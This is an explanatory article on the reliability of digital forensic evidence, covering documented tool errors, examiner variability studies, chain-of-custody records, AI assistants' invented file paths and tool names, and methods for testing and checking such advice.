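An error like this is systematic, so running the same version of CacheBack on the same history again would presumably have produced 84 again. A disagreement between two programs is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which program is right. To find out, someone has to read the raw history file or test both programs on a history with known counts. In this case, people already had the evidence needed to start that investigation but failed to act on it.

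### The time of a browser tab

The other disputed record comes from the trials of Karen Read in Massachusetts. Prosecutors said Read hit her boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe, with her car and left him in the snow on 29 January 2022. Jennifer McCabe, who was with Read when they found him that morning, testified that Read then asked her to look up how long it takes to die of hypothermia.

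McCabe's iPhone contained a search for "hos long to die in cold". Cellebrite's software timed it at 2:27 a.m. and marked it as deleted. Richard Green, a defence expert, also put the search at 2:27. At the first trial, the defence used phone data to argue that McCabe had made such a search about four hours before Read's alleged request, which would have meant that she knew O'Keefe was dying in the snow long before anyone found him (WBUR, 2024).

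Two other experts disagreed. Jessica Hyde testified that McCabe made the search at 6:24 a.m. and had opened the browser tab at 2:27, according to Fox News. Ian Whiffin, a product manager at Cellebrite, had reached a similar conclusion. He told the court that he had examined the databases and files involved and tested his reading "across many different devices", Boston 25 News reported. The defence continued to challenge the analysis at the second trial in 2025, where the jury acquitted Read of murder.

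Whiffin has an obvious interest in how people see his company's software, though Hyde's testimony supports him. The tests are also easy to repeat. An examiner can open a tab on a similar phone, wait an hour, make a search, and see which of the two times each database stores.

If the prosecution's experts are right, 2:27 was a real time on the phone but not the time of the search. If the software assigned the tab's time to the search, it made an association error, but if it only displayed the time ambiguously, the mistake was one of interpretation. Comparing programs might not have helped, because a second program that used the same database field could have shown the same time. Establishing what the time meant required the phone's other records and experiments on devices where the testers knew what the user had done.

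### How much examiners differ

NIST's tests of tools don't measure how well examiners use them, and its scientific review expressly excluded that question. NIST examined it in a separate black-box study, which scores participants' answers without observing how they reach them. For the study, reported in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (2022), Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues gave volunteers two mock cases, one with data from mobile devices and one with a hard drive.

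| Mock case | Registered | Finished | Share who finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile | 394 | 77 | 20% |
| Hard drive | 450 | 102 | 23% |

Each case had 24 questions. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, noted that the number of correct answers varied widely among participants. Lyle and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that examiners had shown they could answer difficult questions about phones and computers. Both can be true, since some participants may have done very well and others badly.

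NIST did not attract enough participants for statistically significant conclusions, and even a larger group of volunteers could have been unrepresentative. With 77 randomly chosen examiners, a result of 50% on a question would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is wide but still informative. But these examiners volunteered, and about four in five of those who registered did not finish. If people who struggled were more likely to drop out, the scores overstate the profession's ability. Busy experts may also have dropped out, which would make the scores too low.

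In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) tested whether examiners agree with one another and whether background information influences them. They had 53 examiners from eight countries analyse the same evidence, and varied the background information about the case. This information biased what the examiners observed, and consistency between examiners was low, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*.

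The influence on observations is the more worrying finding because the examiners differed over which traces they saw, and not just, as one would expect, over what the traces meant. The sample was small, especially within each version of the case, and included nobody from the United States. The study is therefore better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are across the profession.

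Low consistency also limits what a second examiner can contribute. If the two examiners reach different results, at least one has missed or misread something, so they have a reason to look again. Agreement is weaker evidence if both had read the same account of why the suspect must be guilty. The Justice Gap reported that Sunde and Dror saw "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance" in such examinations.

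## Chain of custody when an AI assistant supplies the instruction

Custody records can show that nobody altered a browser history, but not that the examiner looked in the right place or read it correctly. CacheBack's count of 84 would have been just as wrong with a perfect chain of custody. An examiner who takes a file path from an AI assistant has an extra reason to doubt that the location is right.

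### What the records have to show

ISO's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), known as ISO/IEC 27037, list four requirements for handling digital evidence:

- **Auditability:** an independent assessor can follow and evaluate what the examiner did.
- **Repeatability:** the same procedure, with the same tools and under the same conditions, gives the same result later.
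- **Reproducibility:** the same method gives the same result with different tools or under different conditions.
- **Justifiability:** the examiner can defend each choice of action and method.

The standard doesn't prescribe particular tools, and it stops before analysis, the stage at which an examiner is most likely to ask an assistant where to look. ISO's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015), a companion standard, cover that stage. They also deal with repeatability and reproducibility, and call for enough records to allow independent scrutiny. It therefore seems fair to apply the four requirements to the whole examination.

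British police use four older principles from a guide by the Association of Chief Police Officers, ACPO (2012). Horsman (2020), in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, asked whether the principles needed an update, but a national board reviewed the guide in 2021 and judged it still current. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement criminal and financial investigations* policy, updated in February 2026, restates the principles. Investigators should not change data on a device. If access to the original data is necessary, only trained and accredited officers may do it, and they must be able to explain the implications of their actions to a court. Investigators should keep an audit trail that another practitioner could follow to reach the same results. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure these principles are followed.

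NIST's SP 800-86, the 2006 US guide for incident responders, recommends storing evidence securely and keeping a log of everyone who held it, what they did and when. It also recommends that examiners work only on copies and verify that the copies match the original.

### One laptop, from handover to report

The record for the departing employee's laptop might look like the following. The entries and hashes are made up, and each hash is shortened to its first and last four characters.

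| Time | Entry | SHA-256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March, 09:40 | IT manager hands over the laptop. Examiner notes the serial number and seals it in bag 0417. | |
| 2 March, 13:05 | Examiner opens the bag, connects the disk through a write blocker and hashes it. | `7c1e…a940` |
| 2 March, 16:20 | Examiner images the disk and hashes the image. | `7c1e…a940` |
| 3 March, 09:10 | Examiner duplicates the image as `D:\Case14\laptop-copy.dd`, hashes the duplicate and locks the first image away. | `7c1e…a940` |
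| 3 March, 11:25 | Examiner searches the working copy for `C:\ProgramData\AnyDesk\connection_trace.txt`. No such file. | |
| 4 March, 16:30 | Examiner hashes the working copy again. | `7c1e…a940` |
| 5 March, 10:00 | Examiner signs the report. | |

The matching hashes show that the data didn't change between 13:05 on 2 March and the end of the examination. For the time before that, the record depends on the seal and on what people say happened. If the IT manager had switched on the laptop the previous evening to look around, the first hash would have been calculated from the already changed data, and every later hash would still match it.

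On 3 March the examiner searched for AnyDesk, a remote-access program, because the employee says that someone else was controlling his laptop. An AI assistant supplied the path to search. The path is real, and an installed copy of AnyDesk lists incoming connections there. But people can also run AnyDesk without installing it, and then the file is in `AppData\Roaming\AnyDesk` inside the user's own folder. If that happened here, the assistant's answer was a wrong reference, and the report's statement that the examiner found no record of an incoming connection is based on a search of the wrong folder.

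Every entry in the table is true. The search is auditable because an assessor can follow it. Repeating it gives the same empty result, as does searching for the same path with another forensic suite, so the search also satisfies the police principle that another practitioner should reach the same results. It fails only on justifiability, because the examiner can't explain why searching that one place was enough.

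Phones carry a further risk. According to the Home Office policy, investigators can't copy a phone's memory bit for bit, because all access goes through a controller built into the chip. The hash therefore covers only what the tool extracted. The policy also notes that law enforcement no longer routinely extracts everything from a phone, and it suggests narrowing the extraction by timeframe, search terms, file types and apps. Investigators should consider returning the device once they have the relevant material. If a wrong path or app name guided a narrow extraction, the missing data would not be in the copy, but the copy's hash would still match. The owner might have overwritten the data on the phone by the time anyone noticed.

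### Commands on a running device

A bad instruction run on a working copy leaves the original evidence intact, but on a running computer the examiner may be unable to start over. MSAB's *New ISO standard for digital evidence* quotes Maslina Daud, the project editor of ISO/IEC 27037, as calling digital evidence "inherently fragile" because improper handling or examination can easily alter or destroy it. Memory and logs on a running computer change all the time, so there is usually no earlier hash to compare them with.

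The police principle requires responders to be able to explain their actions. A responder who copies a command from an assistant without knowing what it does can't explain its implications to a court, even if the command turns out to be harmless.

If a responder empties the Security log with `wevtutil cl Security`, recording the exact command and time won't restore the log, but it would stop a later examiner from blaming the attacker for clearing it. Windows records only which account cleared the log, and the attacker may have taken over that account.

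### What current guidance says about recording AI use

As of early December 2026, no standards body or government appears to have told forensic examiners to record an AI assistant's advice in their case notes. Judging by their titles, none of the documents on SWGDE's list of publications, updated in July 2026, concerns AI assistants, and the only one about AI is a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis.

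In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026) searched the FBI's June 2026 security policy for criminal justice information and found no rule on generative AI. He did find two state proposals, neither of which is about an examiner's notes. A New York State office proposed legislation that would require police to disclose AI use in their reports, and a Washington State task force proposed that officers attest to having checked AI-assisted reports for accuracy.

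IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that police forces in England and Wales were ordered to stop using AI for court statements and other criminal justice tasks. Some forces had already begun using commercial tools. It is unclear whether the order covers an examiner who asks a chatbot about a registry key.

Courts in New South Wales, Australia, have the most detailed rules. The Supreme Court's practice note took effect on 3 February 2025, and the District Court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it. The equivalent rule in the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* requires an expert to get the court's permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. The application must describe the proposed use and name the program and version. Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating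 AI Into NSW Expert Reports* explains that an expert who gets permission must disclose which parts of the report involved AI and keep records of the prompts, default values and variables, unless the court waives this. The chief justice announced a review of the Supreme Court's note in November 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025), so the details may have changed.

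Even under these rules, an examiner could argue that asking an assistant where AnyDesk keeps its log is research, and that no AI prepared any of the report's content. The other side could answer that the finding depends on the path the assistant gave.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has made a proposal that would probably cover such a question. Under it, experts would confirm that their report identifies and explains any AI they used, except for administrative tasks such as transcription (Expert Witness Institute, *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*). The council's final report recommends a new declaration on AI use and good-practice guidelines for experts, according to the institute. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, has also issued *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial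 Intelligence (AI)*, which sorts uses into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited and leaves experts responsible for their opinions, according to New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026).

The older principles arguably require a record of the conversation, since they call for an audit trail of "all processes followed". One objection is that examiners don't log every web search or every question they ask a colleague. If the examiner has confirmed the path in another way, that confirmation supports the finding and the conversation is only background. This objection is good when a search finds something, but much weaker when it finds nothing, because a negative finding depends on the path being right.

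### Which entries help

An examiner could record five things about a piece of advice, and some help much more than others to meet the four requirements.

| Entry | Auditability | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Justifiability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Identifies the source of the advice | Helps only while the model is available | No help | Little help |
| Prompt | Shows what the examiner asked | Lets someone ask again, perhaps with another answer | Lets someone ask another model, which may share the error | Shows the examiner's assumptions |
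| Full answer | Shows what the examiner relied on | No help | No help | Shows any warnings or alternatives the examiner ignored |
| Check performed | Shows how the examiner tested the advice | Good, if the test data still exist | Good, with another tool | The main support for the choice |
| Command run, or path searched | Shows what happened to the evidence | Good on a working copy | Good, with an equivalent tool | Shows the action but not the reason |

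The last two entries do most of the work, and both would be necessary if the path had come from a handbook. An examiner short of time should record them first. A complete entry for the AnyDesk search might look like this:

> At 10:50, I asked the assistant (model and version noted, web search on) where AnyDesk records incoming connections on Windows 10, and saved the conversation as `chat-01.pdf` (SHA-256 `51d8…0b7e`). At 11:05, I ran AnyDesk on a test computer, once installed and once without installing it, and found the file in two places. At 11:25, I searched the working copy for both paths.

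The prompt is still worth keeping, because it can show what the examiner was trying to achieve. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a criminal appeal in which a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement, with a prompt that gave the goal as "to achieve the highest sentence". The case involved no forensic examination, but an examiner can slant a question too. An examiner who asks "Where would I find proof that he copied the files?" instead of "Where does Windows 10 record connected USB devices?" gives the assistant a conclusion. The prompt also shows whether the examiner sent case details to an outside company. Handlogten notes that Directive SRV-230 of the Illinois State Police forbids its staff to put criminal justice information into any public AI system.

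Examiners have to save their exchanges with an AI assistant at the time, because people forget them. *How not to use AI in expert evidence* (Mosby) describes an expert who could not recall his prompts to Copilot.

### Why a saved conversation is not repeatable

A saved conversation lets others audit the advice, but they may not get the same advice by asking again. The software draws tokens at random, and when Scanlon and colleagues submitted one network packet to ChatGPT 100 times, they got several different answers. The answer can also depend on things the transcript may not show, such as the company's hidden instructions to the model, what the service has stored about the user, or the web pages it retrieved that day.

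Companies also replace their models. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so nobody can rerun the 2023 forensic experiments there with the same model. A court case can easily outlast a model. In the Casey Anthony case, the trial came about three years after the second program's result. *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems* (Scanlon, 2026) calls for "AI forensic readiness", which includes preserving evidence from AI systems before someone needs it. An examiner can save the transcript but cannot preserve a model that runs on another company's servers.

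Running a model on the laboratory's own computer, which is possible with ForensicLLM by Sharma and colleagues, avoids much of this problem. The laboratory can keep the model file, record its hash, and fix the settings and random seed. The same prompt should then give the same answer years later on the same hardware and software. An invented path would be reproduced too, so the answer still needs to be checked.

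Another examiner can check the finding by searching the working copy for the recorded path, without repeating the conversation with the AI assistant. Only the choice of path came from that conversation, and the original examiner can justify it with a test on a known device.

### False metadata in documents made with AI

AI can also undermine a document's provenance (where it came from and who made it) even when no examiner has used an assistant. Office documents carry metadata, such as the author and creation date. Yin and colleagues describe metadata as useful for establishing a file's authenticity and tracing manipulation, particularly in cases of corporate espionage and stolen intellectual property.

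In *Attys Beware*, Garrie, Deutsch and Ward Doran (2025) had several AI tools create office documents and then examined the files. All the tools put false information in the metadata, including dates, authors and comments. Some of it concerned the developer of the code the AI used to create the files. Using forensic suites such as EnCase and Magnet Axiom, they also found false hash values, version histories and timestamps, which the suites displayed as genuine. They don't name the AI tools or give the number of documents, so the test shows that this happens but not how often.

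They attribute the false fields to the model's tendency to guess, but for some fields there is a simpler explanation. Assistants often create a Word file by running a short program, and many such programs use python-docx, a library that starts each document from a template. Unless the program changes the fields, the author is "python-docx", the comment is "generated by python-docx" and the creation date is in December 2013. These errors would be the same in every file, so an examiner who knows the template can recognise them. The template wouldn't explain the false hash values, which the model may well have invented.

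A chain of custody doesn't protect against this, because the false date was in the file before anyone seized it. The examiner's hash will be correct, but it will cover the false date too. Suppose the employee's USB stick holds a customer list that an assistant made for him last month. If its metadata gives 2013 as the creation date, the list could seem to predate his job, or he could seem to have backdated it. The examiner would have to compare that date with traces the assistant didn't write, such as the file system's timestamps or a browser record of the download.

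## How a model's invented names compare with a tool's documented errors

Forensic programs make mistakes too, but an assistant's invented paths differ from a program's bugs in how examiners can find them and what anyone can do about them afterwards. The table compares a documented error in a forensic tool with an invented name or path from an assistant that runs on a company's servers.

| Property | Documented error in a tool | Invented name or path from an assistant |
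| --- | --- | --- |
| What testers count | Failed test cases or anomalies, for one function of one version | Names, answers, runs or cases, depending on the study |
| Does it recur? | Yes, whenever the same conditions occur | Often, with a probability that depends on the question and its wording |
| Does it stay fixed within a version? | Yes, if the data and settings are the same | Not reliably |
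| Can the examiner see it? | Often not, because the output looks normal | Usually for a tool name, often not for a path |
| Who can reproduce it? | Anyone with the same version and data | Anyone can try while the company offers the model, but the answer may differ |
| Who publishes corrections? | The vendor, and sometimes outside testers | Nobody routinely does so for individual names |

### What counts as one error

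Suppose an examiner asks an assistant ten questions during a case. Nine answers give one correct path each, and the tenth lists 11 paths, six of them invented. The error rate is 30% if counted by path, 10% by answer and 100% by case. Djire and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted invented software packages. A rate across all names gives more weight to questions that produce long lists, so they also calculated a rate for the typical question.

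The choice of what to count also affects forensic results. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, 40 of the 42 items a model picked out were correct, or 95.2%. After the researchers merged items from the same database row, 24 of 26 records were correct, or 92.3%. Both samples are small. If the 42 items were independent, two errors would be compatible with a true error rate from about 0.6% to 16%. The study also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but that figure is based on the assumption that it missed nothing.

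The same choice arises in testing ordinary tools. Wickramasekara and colleagues prepared 10,968 test scenarios for AutoDFBench 1.0, of which 8,147 concern deleted files and only 49 concern the Windows registry. One error rate for all the scenarios would mostly measure how well a tool recovers deleted files. The researchers instead average the scores for five areas, which gives the 49 registry scenarios as much weight as the 8,147 deleted-file scenarios.

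### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A tool's error normally recurs exactly when the same steps are repeated. In *Do you dare to try Test-Driven Forensics?*, Külper, Lambertz and Rybalka (2026) tested PECmd, Zimmerman's program for Prefetch files, on a simulated Windows 11 computer. They started the registry editor ten times, ran PECmd after each start, and checked that the run count had gone up by one and the time was right. PECmd passed every check. If it had miscounted, anyone with the same version could have repeated the steps and seen the same wrong number.

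An assistant may give a real path in one chat and an invented one in the next. Fixing the model's settings only partly reduces this variation. When Djire and colleagues had small models always choose the most probable token, the overall rate of invented packages did not vary between runs, whereas with ordinary random sampling it varied by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Users have less control over a model that runs on a company's servers. Yun and colleagues set the randomness to zero and fixed the random seed where the services allowed it, but they warn that this does not guarantee identical output.

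Inventions are partly systematic, though. All five models in Churilov's survey invented the same 104 package names, and ChatGPT misread the Heartbleed packet in all 100 attempts. It makes more sense to treat each question as having its own probability of producing an invented name, close to zero for some and close to one for others. If a model nearly always gets an obscure app's path wrong, that error is much like a tool always misreading a particular browser version.

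### Easier to expose, harder to correct

Examiners can often catch an invented tool name by looking it up. In 2023, anyone could open Zimmerman's page and see that it listed no "SuperFetch Parser". By contrast, CacheBack's count of 84 visits looked ordinary, and only a second program's results revealed a problem.

Checking a result with a second program doesn't always settle whether it is correct. The two registry readers in AutoDFBench 1.0, python-registry and regipy, differed even on files without damage or manipulation. In a test of different data types, python-registry scored only 0.25 against regipy's output. Some of the difference may be formatting, since the scoring compares text and can't distinguish harmless variations from real errors.

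Most of this advantage disappears for file paths, because there is no complete list of them and a failed search doesn't show whether the path was invented. A false description of real data can be as hard to notice as a parsing bug.

A tool's vendor can fix a bug once for every laboratory that installs the update. SafeBack's vendor fixed its copying fault within two days. Nobody can correct a single invented path in a language model as neatly, because a newly trained model may invent other paths. A public list of known inventions is the closest substitute. It could be worth having, since the shared names accounted for so many of the inventions in Churilov's survey, but it would miss any that nobody had reported.

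Tools don't always meet this ideal. Külper and colleagues ran 25 versions of Autopsy, a free forensic suite, on the same NIST test image. They compared each version's spreadsheet of recent user activity with the oldest version's and found 16 changes to cell contents, six additions of rows and four changes of structure. Version 4.16.0 left out the recycle bin sheet, and version 4.21.0 produced no spreadsheet. The release notes explained only a few of the differences.

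Some of the changes may have been corrections, because the oldest version wasn't necessarily right. But an examiner who relied on the release notes would have missed most of them, including the lost recycle bin sheet. Finding a bug doesn't help laboratories that never hear about it, and a later version can introduce another. At least a laboratory can keep a copy of Autopsy 4.16.0 and demonstrate the fault years later.

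An invented tool name is usually a smaller problem than a parsing bug. A wrong path or a false description of data is at least as serious as the bug, because it can be just as hard to notice and there is no corrected version to install.

### If an assistant only supplies leads

Someone could object that an assistant needs no error rate because it suggests where to look, as a colleague or a blog might, and nobody asks for a blog's error rate. The examiner opens the file and reports what it contains, so on this view it doesn't matter where the suggestion came from.

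This argument works well for many positive findings. If an assistant suggests the `USBSTOR` key and the examiner finds a USB stick listed there, the entry exists regardless of how often the assistant is wrong elsewhere. The examiner still has to establish what the entry means, as they would if a blog had suggested the key.

The argument fails when a search finds nothing, because the value of an empty result depends on how likely the path was to be wrong. The examiner needs either an error rate or an independent check of the path. The argument also does not cover leads the assistant omitted. If a program leaves traces in three places and the assistant names two, the examiner can verify both and still miss the third. On a running computer, a wrong command may destroy evidence before anyone has checked the advice.

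Even where examiners check everything, the time a laboratory should set aside for checking depends on whether one path in five is wrong or one in a thousand. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) describe language models as a complement to human expertise and still conclude that the field needs a way to evaluate them as forensic tools. Wickramasekara and colleagues, citing Horsman, note that digital forensics doesn't demand perfect tools but does require accurate reporting of their reliability and limits. It seems reasonable to require the same reporting for AI assistants.

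### Testing models on NIST's pattern

Studiawan and colleagues based their method on NIST's tool tests. They used a simulated Windows 11 computer to search the web, download and install Firefox, read a tutorial and shut down, and they recorded every step on video. The free program Plaso then turned the disk's traces into a timeline. The full timeline was too long for ChatGPT, so they gave GPT-4o about 2,000 lines and set it three scored tasks:

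- Find all lines that match a search term, for five terms.
- Find suspicious events.
- Summarise many small events as one user action, such as a web search.

The answers were scored with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's words and word sequences overlap with a reference text. The table gives the average of these scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Without added knowledge | With added knowledge |
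| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for terms | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Suspicious events | 0.127 | 0.984 |
| Summary of one type of event | 0.134 | 1.000 |
| Summary of several types | 0.106 | 0.775 |

The added knowledge led GPT-4o almost directly to the right answers, which makes its improvement less impressive. For the summaries, it received dftpl, the program the researchers had used to produce the reference answers, so it mainly had to run it. For suspicious events, it received the keywords that defined the right answers. The high scores therefore show that it could follow instructions and run a tool. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a correct answer scores badly if it is worded differently, as in Studiawan and colleagues' example of "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000". In the last task, GPT-4o lost points for listing correct events in a different order.

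Scoring by overlap would be worse for paths. If the right answer is `C:\Windows\System32\winevt\Logs\Security.evtx` and the assistant gives the same path ending in `System.evtx`, nearly all of the text matches, but the examiner opens the wrong log. A test of paths needs exact matching, except for harmless differences such as capitalization and the user's name.

The first version of *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written programs only on text searching. Five models wrote scripts to find given words in NIST's test images, and the researchers ran the scripts and compared the results with NIST's answers. Each model attempted each of the 121 search tasks ten times for every combination of two programming languages and two prompts, one short and one detailed, for a total of 24,200 tests.

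| Model | Average F1, short prompt | Average F1, detailed prompt | Best of ten, detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.411 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.427 |
| WaveCoder | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.379 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.165 |

In 11 of its 4,840 tests, GPT-4o achieved a perfect score of 1. Its average score was about seven times higher with the detailed 418-word prompt, which suggested libraries and commands, than with the short 105-word prompt, so a GPT-4o result would mean little unless the prompt was reported with it.

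The last column shows the best of the ten attempts at each task. An examiner can't pick out the best attempt in a real case, because that requires knowing the right answer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they couldn't run a script, read the error message and fix the script. Current agents can, so the scores are a poor guide to their performance. The gap between the average and the best attempt still matters for designing tests, because a single attempt could have given a very misleading score.

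AutoDFBench 1.0 added tests on deleted files, file carving, the registry and SQLite databases, but its researchers tested the scoring system rather than any new models. They had to leave out six of the deleted-file tests because NIST's published answers were incomplete. Neither version includes questions about where an artefact is located.

### A test for paths

A test of an assistant's paths could borrow most of its parts from this work. It needs a fixed set of questions, a verified list of answers for each version of the operating system, and several runs in fresh chats. A few entries might look like this:

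| Question asks for | Version stated | Accepted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted files | Windows XP | `C:\RECYCLER` |
| Deleted files | Windows 10 | `C:\$Recycle.Bin` |
| Deleted files | None | Both paths with their versions, or a request for the version |
| A log that has never existed | Windows 10 | A statement that no such log is known |

The third question allows for an examiner who forgets to mention the version. Yun and colleagues scored their models similarly, giving credit for "insufficient evidence" when the supplied records didn't support an answer. The last question is deliberately misleading. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of software packages, distinguishes names that a model invents unprompted from names that a leading question induces. Testers should report the results for misleading questions separately, because they could otherwise make the error rate almost as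 high as they like by adding more such questions.

The answer list would take the most work. For each entry, someone has to install the right version, perform the action and record where the trace appears. ADARE, an open-source system by Külper and colleagues, automates this on simulated computers. It starts from a clean copy, clicks through the action and checks for the expected trace.

One of their experiments shows why the version matters. They opened a document on several versions of Ubuntu and Kubuntu, two related Linux systems, and looked for `recently-used.xbel`, a file that lists recently opened documents. Kubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 didn't create the file, but 24.04 did. Ubuntu 20.04 created it but recorded the time of the visit as 31 December 1969. The answer list should therefore include what the data mean as well as where they are.

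Külper and colleagues say that USB devices are difficult to emulate on simulated computers, so the entry for `USBSTOR` may need a real computer and USB stick. Licences also prevent them from sharing copies of Windows, so other laboratories have to rebuild those test systems from instructions. ADARE covers desktop systems, and phones would need a different set-up.

For the main count, testers could use only the first path in each answer, so that long lists don't dominate. They would record it as correct, invented or wrong, and count refusals separately. They should also publish every failed question, as NIST does with anomalies, because a laboratory that mostly examines phones needs to know whether the failures concern phones.

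Three hundred questions about different artefacts would be a sensible start. As with tool tests, no errors in 300 independent names would put the 95% upper bound near 1%. If the assistant made 12 errors, the observed rate would be 4%, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 2.3% to 6.9%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of names, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. These limits apply only to questions like those in the test, so the 300 questions should be a random sample of what examiners ask. If testers divide them equally among six operating systems, each system gets 50 questions, and a perfect result for one system shows only that the model's error rate on that system is probably below about 6%.

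Repeated runs don't reduce the number of questions needed. Asking 30 questions ten times each also yields 300 names, but if the assistant always gives the same answer to a question, those 300 names provide no more evidence than 30. The upper bound after a perfect result would then be about 9.5%. For partial repetition, statisticians divide the number of names by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, 300 names count as about 55, and the bound is near 5%. Repeated runs still help separate inventions that recur from those that appear once.

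Testers would have to repeat the whole test after each model update, much as Churilov repeated the package test on newer models. But small improvements are hard to detect. A tester would need about 1,140 independent names from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2%. Asking both models the same questions could reduce that number if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Testers should keep some questions secret, because companies may train later models on the published ones.

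A company may also change its service without announcing a new model. A laboratory could watch for this by asking 30 randomly chosen questions every week. If a change altered the usual answers to 10% of all the questions, the 30 would include at least one affected question about 96% of the time.

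## How to check a tool name, path or command before using it

An examiner can check most of an assistant's suggestions without touching the evidence. The six steps below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest, except for the record, which comes last.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the tool on its maker's own page | Invented tool names | Real tools that do a different job |
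| 2. Find the path in a curated artefact list or a published study | Many invented paths | Real paths that nobody has listed, and entries that have gone out of date |
| 3. Match the operating system and program version to the device | Paths from another version | Folders that a user or administrator has moved |
| 4. Try the tool and path on a test image or test computer that contains the trace | Most wrong paths and wrong tools, and many false descriptions of data | Conditions that the test doesn't reproduce |
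| 5. Confirm the finding with a second tool | Bugs in one of the tools | Errors that both tools share |
| 6. Record the check | Nothing by itself, but it lets others find what the examiner missed | Anything that nobody rereads |

### Checking "SuperFetch Parser"

In 2023, ChatGPT recommended a "SuperFetch Parser" by Eric Zimmerman to Scanlon and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a user had run a file. An examiner who gets the same answer should go directly to Zimmerman's page, because the assistant's link may be invented too. The page doesn't list that tool, but it does list PECmd, which reads Prefetch files.

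PECmd may not be the tool that the invented name describes. Superfetch is a real Windows feature that keeps its own databases, such as `AgAppLaunch.db`, in the Prefetch folder, and PECmd doesn't read them. The examiner therefore has to go back to the original question, whether someone ran a program, and choose a tool for that. Picking the tool with the closest name can fail, as it would have with "ShimDBExtractor".

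The next step is to look up the folder in a curated list such as the Digital Forensics Artifacts Repository, a public collection of text files that forensic programs can also read. Its entry for Prefetch gives the pattern `%%environ_systemroot%%\Prefetch\*.pf`, where `%%environ_systemroot%%` stands for the Windows folder. The Artifact Genome Project, which researchers at the University of New Haven set up, is a database of artefacts that examiners submit and reviewers vet. Both depend on volunteers, so they cover popular programs best. For a new program, a published study may be the only source. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), for example, is based on a forensic analysis of the agent OpenClaw.

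The Prefetch entry lists the operating system as Windows but doesn't distinguish between versions. Windows 10 compresses its Prefetch files, so a program written for Windows 7 may find the right folder but be unable to read the files in it. The examiner needs to check that PECmd's documentation covers the laptop's version of Windows.

To test PECmd, the examiner starts a program three times on a spare Windows 10 computer, writes down the times, and then runs PECmd. The output should show three runs and the right time for the last one. Külper and colleagues did much the same on Windows 11, and PECmd passed. If the examiner used a tool for another artefact, or the wrong folder, the three runs would be missing.

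A second tool can then read the same Prefetch file from the working copy. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) describes a parser in Velociraptor, a free program for collecting traces from computers. The parser returns the name and path of the program that was run, the run count and the last-run times, so the examiner can compare its output with PECmd's field by field. If the outputs agree, the examiner can rule out a bug that affects only one of the tools. Both tools would still make the same mistake if their programmers relied on the same incorrect description of the file format. The test with known runs protects better against that.

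Neither tool can show who started the program. The examiner needs another artefact for that, such as `UserAssist`, which belongs to a specific user account.

### Checking a Google Drive path

Scanlon and colleagues don't list the cloud storage paths that failed, but an outdated one makes a realistic example. Suppose an assistant says that Google Drive for Desktop keeps its settings in this file:

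`C:\Users\<name>\AppData\Local\Google\Drive\user_default\sync_config.db`

The first step doesn't help much, because Google's page will only confirm that the program is real. The second step may mislead the examiner. The file belongs to Backup and Sync, which Google replaced in 2021, and older lists and studies correctly describe the file. An examiner who stops there will search the laptop, find no such file, and may conclude that the employee didn't use Google Drive.

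An examiner can catch the mistake by checking which version of the program was installed. Google Drive for Desktop normally installs in `C:\Program Files\Google\Drive File Stream`, in a subfolder named after the version number. If the working copy has that folder, the examiner needs a path for the newer program, which by default keeps its data in `AppData\Local\Google\DriveFS`. Each account has a folder there, named with a long number, that contains a database called `metadata_sqlite_db`.

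Users and administrators can move the folder where Google Drive stores copies of files, so it may not be in the default location. An examiner who finds the program but no data should look first for a changed setting, then for signs of deletion. A Prefetch file for `GoogleDriveFS.exe` would show that the program had run, even if its data folder is gone.

For the test, the examiner installs the same version on a spare computer, signs in with a new account, uploads a file named `test-0417.txt` and looks for that name in the database. Sometimes this isn't possible, because cloud programs update themselves and the company may no longer offer the version on the laptop or let it connect. The examiner can then test the nearest available version, but should note this in the record.

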